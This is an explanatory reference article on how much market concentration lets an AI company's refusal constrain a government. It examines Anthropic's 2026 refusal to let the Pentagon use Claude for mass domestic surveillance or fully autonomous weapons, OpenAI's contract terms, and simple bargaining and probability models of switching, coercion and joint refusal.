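# How concentrated the frontier AI market must be for a company's refusal to constrain a government

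## What it means for a company's refusal to constrain a government

Companies that develop advanced AI models decide who may use them and for what. They sometimes refuse government customers, either by declining to supply them at all or by supplying them only on condition that they forgo certain uses. Suppose a defence ministry wants a model to sift the communications of its country's citizens, and the developer refuses. The ministry can drop the plan, buy a model from another company, or use the state's powers against the developer. How much the refusal constrains the ministry depends on which option is easiest for it, and that depends in part on how many other companies have a comparable model and would sell it.

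In February 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The litigation was still open in November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

### Usage policies, contracts and technical controls

A usage policy is a developer's published list of what customers may not do with its products. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version that ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, dates to 12 November 2026, covers anyone who submits inputs to Claude, including through a cloud provider or reseller. Anthropic forbids them to use Claude to develop weapons or targeting software, or to track people without their consent. If it suspects a breach, it can warn users or limit or end their access. It also reserves the right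 to set different limits in contracts with governments if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) gives foreign intelligence analysis as an example of what such a contract may allow, but keeps the bans on domestic surveillance and on the design or use of weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, in a copy from October 2025, instead ruled out national security and intelligence work unless the company had reviewed and approved it.

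Whether such a policy binds a government depends on how the government buys. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, describes the American routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). When an agency buys AI as an ordinary commercial product, the vendor's standard terms, including its usage policy, are the starting point, and the vendor need not grant the agency broader rights than other customers have. An agency that adds an AI feature to an existing software licence usually keeps that licence's terms. One that orders from the General Services Administration's schedule of government-wide contracts gets the terms that body negotiated. An agency can also negotiate its own terms under Part 15 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal contracts, but this is slow. "Other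 transaction" agreements fall outside the regulation, and the two sides can agree on whatever terms they like. The Pentagon used them in 2025 for awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI. Tillipman stresses that contractors routinely restrict the government's use of their products. The Pentagon instead wanted Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which leaves the buyer free to do anything the law permits.

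A contractual limit cannot by itself stop a government from using a model in a prohibited way. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) explains that a company in dispute with the government under an ordinary federal contract must usually keep performing and claim money later. If the company ends the contract, the use it objected to has already happened. To intervene in time, a developer needs technical controls. It can train the model to decline certain requests, run classifiers that monitor the customer's use, or keep the model on servers where it can cut off access. OpenAI claims "full discretion" over such controls in its Pentagon agreement. Tillipman could not determine from the published clauses whether the Pentagon could demand the removal of a classifier that blocks a lawful use.

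### Frontier developers and open-weight models

A frontier developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability available at the time. California's SB 53, as summarised in Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, instead defines it as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a computer's basic arithmetic steps), and classes it as "large" if its annual revenue is above $500 million. That threshold gives regulators the firm line they need, but it is less useful for judging a refusal, since a company can pass it and still be well behind the best. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google meet the stricter capability test, and the Pentagon included xAI alongside them in its 2025 awards.

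These companies sell access to their best models but keep the models themselves. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers set by training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it without the developer's consent. After that, the developer has little left to withhold. Sanders and Schneier (2026) note in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* that the Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, and that developers often license them permissively for government use. A state with its own hardware can therefore always get a model from some willing supplier, though the model may not be good enough for the task.

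### What a refusal can achieve

A refusal may prevent the use. This outcome is the hardest to achieve, because either every capable supplier has to decline or the government has to decide that the use is not worth the trouble of getting around the refusal.

A refusal may only delay the use, or leave the state to do the same thing with a worse model. President Trump's February 2026 order to stop using Anthropic's products gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) reports that the military kept using Claude in its strikes on Iran because the model was too deeply integrated into classified systems to remove. Replacing a model can therefore take months. A delay of that length could amount to prevention for a government in the middle of a war, but it would matter little to one planning a surveillance programme to last a decade.

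The state may instead accept changed terms, in which case the developer's gain depends on the wording. OpenAI lists three red lines in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (the Pentagon's other official name): no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. But the published clauses mostly refer back to existing law and Pentagon directives, and Tillipman, writing in Washington Technology, finds that they give OpenAI no free-standing right to prohibit an otherwise lawful use.

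A refusal can also change a contract's terms without preventing the use the company objects to. For example, a ministry can sign a contract that excludes surveillance, use the model for everything else, and buy a second company's model for the surveillance. The first company has kept its own product out of the surveillance programme, which may be all it wanted, but the programme still goes ahead.

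### Accept, switch or coerce

A simple rule ties these outcomes to the state's choices. It is this reference's own illustration, built on standard bargaining theory, in which a party's strength rests on its outside option: what it gets if it walks away and takes its best alternative. Let a developer's condition cost the state an amount *c*, the value to the state of whatever the condition rules out. The state can then do one of three things:

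- accept the condition, at a cost of *c*;
- switch to a willing supplier, at a cost of *m* + *s*, where *m* is the capability margin (how much more the refuser's model is worth to the state, for the use in question, than the best model from a willing supplier) and *s* is the switching cost (the money, time and disruption of replacing one model with another);
- coerce the developer, at a cost of *k*, which covers the legal and political price of forcing or punishing it and the cooperation the state loses by doing so.

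The state takes the cheapest of the three courses, so the refusal constrains it only if *c* is less than both *m* + *s* and *k*.

Suppose the refusing company's model is worth 100 units to the state and the best willing rival's is worth 90. The state would also lose 5 by switching, so moving to the rival would leave it 15 worse off. Coercing the company would leave it 20 worse off, so the state prefers to switch and accepts only conditions that take away 15 or less. If the company excludes a single task worth 8, the state signs. If it excludes a group of uses worth 17, the state leaves, because it would get 83 by accepting and 85 by switching. The state also leaves if the company refuses to supply anything, since it would then lose the full 100 by staying. The same company in the same market can therefore constrain the state with a narrow condition but not with a broad one.

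A bigger lead helps the developer only until the state would lose less by coercing it than by leaving. If the best willing rival's model were worth 50, the state would lose 55 by leaving, but it still wouldn't accept a condition that made it lose 30, since it would lose only 20 by coercing the developer.

These quantities are all hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) lists the difficulty and cost of switching models among the questions Congress might still ask. The margin also varies with the use. Sanders and Schneier call the top models "increasingly commodified", citing evidence that users prefer the best model to the second, third or tenth best only about six times in ten, but general preferences are weak evidence about specialised work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to only about 50 partners, citing how capable the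 model was at finding and exploiting software flaws. A government may face a wide margin for cyber operations and almost none for drafting memos in the same month.

The cost of a condition, *c*, may be the hardest quantity to determine, because officials can object to a condition that rules out nothing they plan to do. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) treats the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as one about authority: the government did not accept that a company's usage policy could override the government's own finding that a use was lawful. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) describes the underlying worry as "supplier boundary control", the risk that a vendor's policies, updates or withdrawal of service will change what a military can in practice decide to do. A state that thinks this way includes in *c* the precedent that accepting a condition would set,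 so even a narrow condition can become unacceptable.

### Where the number of developers comes in

The number of developers does not appear in the rule and matters only indirectly. In the example, the most the state will tolerate is 15 whether one company or ten would sell it a model worth 90, provided that the one company has the capacity to serve the state.

With more developers, it is more likely that one is close behind the refuser, which shrinks the margin, and that at least one is willing to sell. If each rival would refuse with a probability of 0.8, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one willing supplier is 49 per cent with three rivals and 89 per cent with ten. Real companies watch one another, so their decisions are not independent, which can raise or lower that chance. In February 2026, Just Security's *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety* urged OpenAI,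 Google and xAI to stand with Anthropic, arguing that the scarcity of frontier models creates leverage only if the companies use it collectively. By then, xAI had reportedly signed an agreement without restrictions.

How much a government loses by coercing a supplier also depends on how many suppliers there are. A government that cripples one of ten loses little, but one that cripples one of three damages its own access to the technology. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar argument to a US appeals court in October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Mythos as an example of what it could lose by excluding Anthropic. They were asking the court to reconsider a ruling against the company, so their argument is advocacy rather than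 measurement, but the loss they describe is a real component of *k*.

Economists usually measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is calculated by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (2024), the index ranges from near zero, for a market with many firms of similar size, to 10,000, for a market with a single firm, and US agencies generally consider a market above 1,800 highly concentrated.

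The index is better than a head count. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Antitrust Basics*, from a free-market think tank, compares two markets of four firms each: with equal shares the HHI is 2,500, and with one firm at 97 per cent and the others at 1 per cent each it is 9,412. But market shares are a record of past sales, and a state that has just met a refusal needs to know who would sell to it now. Take the four equal firms. If one refuses and the other three are willing, the refusal achieves very little; if all four refuse, the state has nowhere to go. The HHI is 2,500 either way. In the lopsided market, the firm with 97 per cent can refuse in vain if one of its small rivals has a model nearly as good and can expand quickly. (The residual supply index, which compares the supply left without one firm to total demand, comes closer to the point.)

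Market shares can also shift quickly when a large buyer wants them to. Just Security noted that in February 2026 Claude was the only model integrated into the US military's classified systems. That narrow market therefore had an HHI of 10,000. By 1 May, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies on those systems, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those agreements don't mean that working replacements were in place, but the sole supplier in February had far less power over its customer than an HHI of 10,000 would suggest.

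### Four views

People who have considered such refusals disagree mainly about how hard it is for a state to switch suppliers or coerce the company. Some hold that a single willing rival is enough to defeat any refusal, because the leading models are so close in capability that switching is easy. Others think that a supplier the state cannot replace can make it accept terms, at least where law and politics make coercion difficult. A more pessimistic view is that being irreplaceable invites coercion or capture, since a state that cannot easily switch will look for the easiest way to make the company comply. Some also doubt that a binding refusal is desirable, because it gives a few firms power over public decisions without voters' consent.

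## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon in 2026

Supporters of all four views cite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over two exclusions in its contract as evidence. By September the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work from Claude to other companies' models, and by late November Anthropic's stock market value was more than a trillion dollars.

### From sole supplier to refusal

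Anthropic began supporting the US military in June 2024, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, although the German broadcaster DW says it began supplying Claude to defence and intelligence agencies that November. It won its Pentagon contract, one of the four awards of up to $200 million, in July 2025. OpenAI had won its own a month earlier, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026), but Anthropic had got onto the classified networks first. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the military's uses of Claude. The data-analytics company Palantir also ran Claude inside the Maven Smart System, a battlefield platform that identifies targets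 in real time, according to The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk*.

Officials seem to have noticed late how much they relied on one company. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's research and technology, later recalled a "whoa moment" when defence leaders realised this and saw that they could lose access (Ma, 2026, *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*).

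Amodei writes that Anthropic's Pentagon contracts had never included the two excluded uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon had bought Claude anyway. The Pentagon's purchasing policy changed in January 2026. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) reports that the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI on 9 January and that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, followed them with a speech on 12 January. In passages that longform.social quotes from one of the memoranda, the Department of War's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), Hegseth called for "any lawful use" wording in contracts and told officials to buy models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". This applied to any developer whose terms were stricter than the law.

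There was also a political quarrel, which Semafor traces to 2025, when Anthropic lobbied against a provision in a federal bill that would have overridden state AI laws. Semafor also reports that the exclusions had already come up when Amodei met Michael in December. Some of what the Pentagon did next may therefore reflect a grudge, which makes the case a less reliable guide to how another government would treat a similar refusal.

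By late February the Pentagon was threatening to remove Claude from its systems and to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It was also threatening to force the company to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production. On 26 February Amodei refused to drop them. He called the last two threats contradictory, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to security. He did not break off talks, however, according to Toropin and O'Brien (2026).

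Amodei objected to surveillance because he thought the law permits too much of it. US agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life, so a promise to stay within the law would not prevent this. He objected to fully autonomous weapons because he thought current models were too unreliable for them, which meant this exclusion might end as the models improved. He had offered to work with the Pentagon on reliability, but it had not accepted.

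The Pentagon's last offer included some of Anthropic's proposed wording on both subjects, according to an unnamed person quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). But Anthropic thought the Pentagon could still set the limits aside whenever it judged that necessary. Emails between Amodei and Michael, which emerged in one of Anthropic's lawsuits at the end of June, support this account. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*, concludes from them that the two men were arguing over who decides how the military uses AI.

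On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation, which excludes a supplier's products from defence contracts. Hegseth added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The letter Anthropic received on 4 March was much narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic sued. A California judge struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court upheld a parallel one on 25 September (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

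Anthropic did not threaten to cut the military off in any of these statements. Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with help from Anthropic's engineers, until the military had changed suppliers, for as long as the government allowed. A company determined to get its way might have threatened to withdraw immediately, on the eve of a war with Iran. By ruling that out, Anthropic made it easier for the Pentagon to switch suppliers and weakened its own bargaining position.

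### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks late on 27 February, hours after Hegseth's announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement contained the same two limits Anthropic had wanted and let the Pentagon use the models for any lawful purpose. Kahn (2026) wrote in *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* that it was unclear how both could be true. OpenAI published the main clauses on 28 February. It published two more on 2 March, after critics objected that the original wording left room for domestic surveillance.

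| | What Anthropic sought | OpenAI's terms, 28 February | OpenAI's terms, 2 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes | No change |
| Domestic surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even where it is lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, consistent with existing law | No intentional surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data, consistent with existing law |
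| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change |
| Safeguards | Explicit exclusions in the contract | Cloud-only deployment, OpenAI's own classifiers, cleared OpenAI staff, a right to terminate | No change |

OpenAI accepted a weaker limit on autonomous weapons than Anthropic had asked for. Anthropic wanted them excluded whatever the Pentagon's rules allowed, whereas OpenAI's clause applies only where those rules already require human control. Existing policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Bloomberg Government judged that Altman's commitment stayed close to this and stopped short of Anthropic's prohibition. OpenAI relies instead on supplying its models only through the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon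 would need a model running on the device itself. But Bloomberg Government points out that a cloud network can potentially run automated decision-making systems too, even if it is easier to shut off.

The difference over surveillance narrowed within three days. OpenAI's first version mentioned only "private information", which would have left the Pentagon free to use location, browsing and financial data bought from brokers, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Amodei had warned about this practice. The second version explicitly covers commercially acquired data and applies to surveillance of US persons in general, so in this respect it is broader than Anthropic's exclusion of mass surveillance. However, it prohibits only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so its effect will depend largely on how government lawyers interpret those words.

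OpenAI also claims that its contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if the government later loosens them. The published clauses offer only limited support for this. They name several laws, including the Fourth Amendment and the National Security Act of 1947, and cite the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, but none excludes later changes to those laws and policies.

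Anthropic had a practical reason to insist on explicit exclusions. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the company argues that it cannot control its models once they are running in classified settings, so the contract was its main protection. OpenAI relies more on its own classifiers, which might block even uses its contract permits if the Pentagon leaves them in place. Duffy notes in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that OpenAI's only way to force the government to comply is to walk away, and the government had just punished Anthropic for thinking it was free to do that.

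OpenAI has published only extracts of the agreement, so outsiders cannot check everything it says about the rest. For example, it says the Pentagon promised not to use its services in intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency without a new agreement, but the published clauses do not include this promise. On 3 March, Axios reported that the two sides had not yet signed the new surveillance wording. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's shifting messages had only raised more questions. Tech Policy Press asked why the administration had accepted limits from OpenAI that it had called an attempt to "seize veto power" when Anthropic proposed them.

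### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

Like OpenAI, xAI was a willing supplier, and by 28 February it had agreed with the Pentagon to run its Grok models on the classified cloud. The Pentagon had reached its agreements with eight companies by 1 May, and Stocktwits' *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment’* names Nvidia and SpaceX among them. The eight companies offered fewer than eight separate substitutes for Claude, since Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker and SpaceX owns xAI. Even so, by 19 May Axios described Anthropic as the developer that, unlike the others, had refused the "all lawful use" standard.

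Moving the work off Claude took far longer than signing the contracts. Before the break, a senior defence official had told Axios that disentangling Claude would be an enormous pain and that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price" for it, as quoted by Duffy. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran within hours of Trump's order, and the Pentagon kept using Claude in the war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Claude was still in use in March when Michael defended the designation on television, according to Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk*. Michael said that month, "This is not just Outlook where you could delete it from your desktop."

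Hegseth had allowed six months for the transition, a period that ended in late August. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models, that Maven had moved "months ago" and that the rest would follow by 30 September, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Even if the Pentagon met that date, the transition took about seven months. When CNBC asked Michael on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he ruled out "war activities", supply-chain work and the things Anthropic refuses to do. In the exchange as Freedom Bunker quotes it, he did not rule out other uses or say whether the remaining 10 per cent had moved.

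There is little independent evidence on whether the replacements work as well as Claude. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster. But he had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute, and he was comparing new products with one the Pentagon was phasing out. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours on government systems. This is weak evidence that Claude is better, because the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for unclassified work, where users could not build agents or connect the model to email.

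Michael also said that the Pentagon's dependence on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes so often. If the Pentagon keeps several models running on its classified networks, it will be able to replace the next developer that refuses much faster than it could replace Anthropic in February.

### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The cancelled contract was worth at most $200 million, a small loss for a company that in February was reportedly on course for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. Kahn saw a much greater danger in Hegseth's claim that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic. Such a ban might have forced Amazon, Google and Nvidia to give up their investments in Anthropic, and many large companies to stop using Claude.

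The narrower designation did less damage. Lockheed Martin said it would turn to other providers and expected "minimal impacts", while Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic outside defence (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Google and Amazon kept offering Claude to commercial customers. Some consumers rewarded Anthropic for its stand, and the company reported more than a million sign-ups a day in the first week of March.

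Anthropic's estimates of its losses are much higher than the value of the contract. In March it told a court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It has since claimed billions in lost business, according to the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which cites Al Jazeera and Reuters and notes that no court has established the figure. Anthropic has a reason to estimate high because it is suing over the designation. But the appeals court accepted in April that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" while the case went on, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported.

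Growth elsewhere far exceeded whatever Anthropic lost. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times the $2.5 billion of a year earlier, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). More than half of that, $17 billion, came in the third quarter. *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (Gulf News) attributes much of the revenue to customers who use the models for coding. The company listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion. It was worth about $1.75 trillion at the first day's closing price, counting shares it has yet to issue, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (The National, 2026). Investors had valued it at $380 billion in February, shortly before the dispute came to a head.

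This doesn't prove that the refusal did not hurt Anthropic, since the company might have grown even faster without the designation. But it could clearly survive losing the Pentagon as a customer. The same order would have been much more dangerous for a developer that depended on defence contracts.

### Prevention, delay or changed terms

It is hard to tell whether the refusal prevented anything, partly because the two sides disagree about what Anthropic refused. On CNBC on 20 November, Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk and complained that its terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. Amodei had described only two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic said in February that, to its knowledge, these exceptions had not affected "a single government mission". Semafor reported that it was unclear whether the military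 had wanted to use Claude for either purpose.

No public evidence so far shows whether the Pentagon has used any company's model for mass domestic surveillance or in a fully autonomous weapon, and much of the evidence would be classified. Anthropic can reasonably claim that it kept Claude out of such uses, but it probably didn't stop the Pentagon from finding another model for them, since xAI had reportedly agreed to supply one without restrictions.

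If the Pentagon did want these uses, the refusal may have delayed them by a few months, until other companies' models were working on the classified networks. The seven months it took to replace Claude are a poor measure of that delay, because Anthropic was happy to support most of the work Claude was doing, and the Pentagon kept using Claude for that work in the meantime.

The refusal probably did more to change OpenAI's terms than Anthropic's, since Anthropic lost its contract. OpenAI had earlier accepted "all lawful uses" on GenAI.mil, according to Semafor, because it was satisfied with the safeguards built into its models. For the classified networks it obtained written limits, and it strengthened the one on surveillance after a public backlash that would probably have been much weaker without Anthropic's stand. OpenAI might have wanted written limits for classified work anyway, and the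 Pentagon may have given up very little by agreeing to them. A Pentagon official told Axios that the added wording showed the dispute was "never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". If so, the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's condition mainly because of the precedent it would set. The Pentagon said in March that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command", and it could accept OpenAI's limits more easily because they let existing law and policy decide most of what the military may do.

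## The view that one willing developer is enough to defeat a refusal

Four days after OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement, Sanders and Schneier argued that refusals like Anthropic's cannot keep the military from getting AI for long. They think AI models are becoming a commodity, so a customer refused by one company can buy much the same thing from another. The leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google overtake one another slightly every few months, and users prefer the best model to a competitor only six times in ten.

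Sanders and Schneier see little wrong with this. They think companies should decide what to sell and on what terms, and the Pentagon should decide whom to buy from. They say the outcome is probably the best for both sides, since the Pentagon had plenty of other options and Anthropic gained a reputation for principle that may be worth more than the lost contracts. They object mainly to the government's threats to punish Anthropic.

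Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made the point more bluntly a week before the break. He wrote in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) that if Anthropic held firm, "the government will simply get unconstrained AI from someone else". He also sees an advantage in the government being able to switch suppliers. A later president might want to drop xAI if it refused to support asylum processing or civil rights enforcement, and could do so easily only if another company would sell.

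### What the state loses by switching

A state that switches developers after a refusal loses any capability advantage the refuser's model had and bears the cost of switching. Holders of this view expect both losses to be small. Suppose five developers have models worth 100, 98, 95, 90 and 80 to the state for some task, and the state can run an open-weight model worth 70 on its own hardware. If only the leader refuses, the state loses 2 plus the cost of switching. If only one of the other four refuses, the state can still use the leader's model, so it loses no capability. It bears the cost of switching only if it was using the refuser's model, and it then gets a better one.

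The state's loss grows only if refusals start with the best developer and continue down the ranking. It loses 10 if the best three developers refuse, and 30 if all five refuse and it falls back on the open-weight model, which nobody can withdraw. Sanders and Schneier rely on this fallback when they say the Pentagon would have options even if no big technology company would supply it. The fallback's value depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best models. The loss may also be brief if the state can wait a few months for a willing supplier to catch up.

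The Pentagon's experience supports only part of this argument. By 25 February one developer, xAI, had accepted its terms, but the Pentagon kept negotiating with OpenAI and Google. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reported that xAI's Grok was "not seen as a wholesale alternative to Claude". The Pentagon evidently wanted a willing developer whose model was close to Claude, and it found one within hours of breaking with Anthropic.

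Switching was also harder than the commodity argument suggests, since moving the work took about seven months. It may be easier next time. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* proposes that militaries design their systems from the start so that they can replace the model.

### The chance that every developer refuses

If each of *n* capable developers refuses with probability *q*, independently of the others, they all refuse with probability *q* to the power *n*. When *q* is 0.9, a state that depends on one developer is refused 90 per cent of the time, but a state with five to choose from is refused by all of them only 59 per cent of the time. When *q* is 0.5, the figure falls from 50 per cent with one developer to about 3 per cent with five.

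*n* counts only the developers whose models are good enough to draw the state away, which depends on what the refuser asks for. With the five models above, we can assume a switching cost of 5 and a state that doesn't find coercion worthwhile. If the leader sets a narrow condition that lowers its model's value to the state by 8, the state will leave only for a model worth more than 97, so the condition holds as long as the developer at 98 also insists on it. If the leader sets a broad condition that lowers the value by 17, the state will leave for any model worth more than 88, so three rivals have to insist on it too. With *q* at 0.5, the narrow condition holds half the time and the broad one an eighth of the time.

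A developer might supply what others refuse even if it wants only the common good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents with that motive who can each take a step that affects the rest. They show that if each acts on its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is optimal. Suppose that a surveillance programme is harmful, and that each of five well-meaning developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it benign. The chance that at least one of them supplies it is then 41 per cent. They propose a principle of conformity to discourage agents from acting alone. A developer that followed it might take its rivals' refusals as a sign that it had misjudged the programme.

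Developers do not decide independently, which makes it more likely that all of them refuse. In a simple model, there is a probability *r* that all *n* developers follow a common influence and make the same choice, and otherwise they decide separately. If each developer refuses with probability *q*, the chance that all of them refuse is *rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*ⁿ. The correlation between any two developers' decisions is also *r*.

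| Chance that all refuse | One developer | Three developers | Five developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.9, independent | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| *q* = 0.9, correlation 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| *q* = 0.5, independent | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.03 |
| *q* = 0.5, correlation 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.27 |

Correlation matters most when each developer is only moderately likely to refuse. With five developers and *q* at 0.5, a correlation of 0.5 makes a joint refusal more than eight times as likely. Adding developers also lowers the chance of a joint refusal by less, because at these values it never falls below 0.25, however many developers there are.

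But the chance that every developer refuses can't exceed the chance that the most willing one does, however correlated their decisions are. If one company would turn the state down only 5 per cent of the time, all of them refuse at most 5 per cent of the time. According to Business Today (2026), Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in March that he expected at least one other developer, which he assumed would be xAI, to tell the government, in effect, "We'll do whatever you want."

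The same logic applies in reverse to bodies that decide by consensus. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (van Elteren and Kleshnina, 2026) models the Antarctic Treaty's meetings, where any one member can block a proposal. In the model, the member least willing to let a proposal pass sets the limit on what the group can adopt, no matter how many other members disagree. Among AI developers, any one company can defeat a refusal, so the company most willing to sell sets the limit on what the others can withhold.

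Law, shared norms and pressure from staff can all lead developers to make the same decision. Law is the most powerful, since a statute forbidding every developer to supply AI for a particular use would push *q* close to 1 for all of them. But the constraint would then come from the legislature, and the companies' own policies would hardly matter.

A shared influence can also push developers towards compliance. Hegseth's January memorandum gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into the department's AI contracts, and the General Services Administration has drafted a similar clause for civilian agencies, according to Tillipman. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes planned procurement rules that would require vendors to grant irrevocable rights for lawful government use. The Pentagon buys so much technology that its requirements can become de facto rules well beyond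 military systems, as Axios' *AI policy's new power center* (2026) points out.

The designation of Anthropic added a threat to these rules. MeriTalk reports that the former national security officials who supported Anthropic in October told the court that no company could keep its safety commitments "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". Such pressure reduces the chance of a joint refusal more than the chance of a single one. If it lowered *q* from 0.9 to 0.5, a lone developer would still refuse half the time, but the chance that five independent developers all refused would drop from 59 per cent to 3 per cent.

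### Why a common front is unstable

In a competitive market, a developer can charge the state at most the difference between its own model's value and that of the next best willing supplier. Without switching costs, the developer whose model is worth 95 wins no business while either of the two better developers is willing to sell. Once both refuse, it can charge a premium of 5, because the state's next best choice is worth 90. If the developer at 90 also refuses, the premium rises to 15, and if the developer at 80 joins them, it rises to 25. Each company that joins the refusal therefore increases the profit the remaining developer can make by selling to the state.

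The premium is limited if the other developers will still sell on conditions. If the leader offers its model with a condition that lowers its value to the state by 17, to 83, the developer whose model is worth 95 can charge a premium of at most 12 for unrestricted use. A common front is therefore somewhat more stable when its members exclude a few uses than when they refuse to supply anything.

A willing supplier may also be rewarded with better contract terms. When the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's written limits, it had just lost Anthropic as a supplier and had only Grok to fall back on, which may help explain why it agreed.

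Just Security accepted that taking Anthropic's place would seem rational from a narrow commercial perspective, but replied to the commodity argument that the few frontier developers would have leverage if they refused together. On the figures above, the leader acting alone can impose a condition that costs the state up to 2 plus the switching cost. If all five developers insist on the same condition, the state's only alternative is the open-weight model, so the condition can cost the state up to 30 plus the switching cost, as long as coercing the developers would cost it more than accepting.

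Just Security also argued that it would be short-sighted for developers to accept terms that another had refused. Their other safety promises would lose credibility, and powerful customers would learn that pressure works. A company cannot check that a military is using its model lawfully inside classified systems, and it may share the blame for any harm, as Facebook did for years after ethnic cleansing in Myanmar. These are good reasons for the industry as a whole to refuse, but weaker ones for any single company, because much of the damage would come later and fall on its competitors too, while the company that signs gets the contract now. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) finds the same problem in universities' military research, where restraint is "socially preferable but individually costly".

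### What employees asked for and what their companies did

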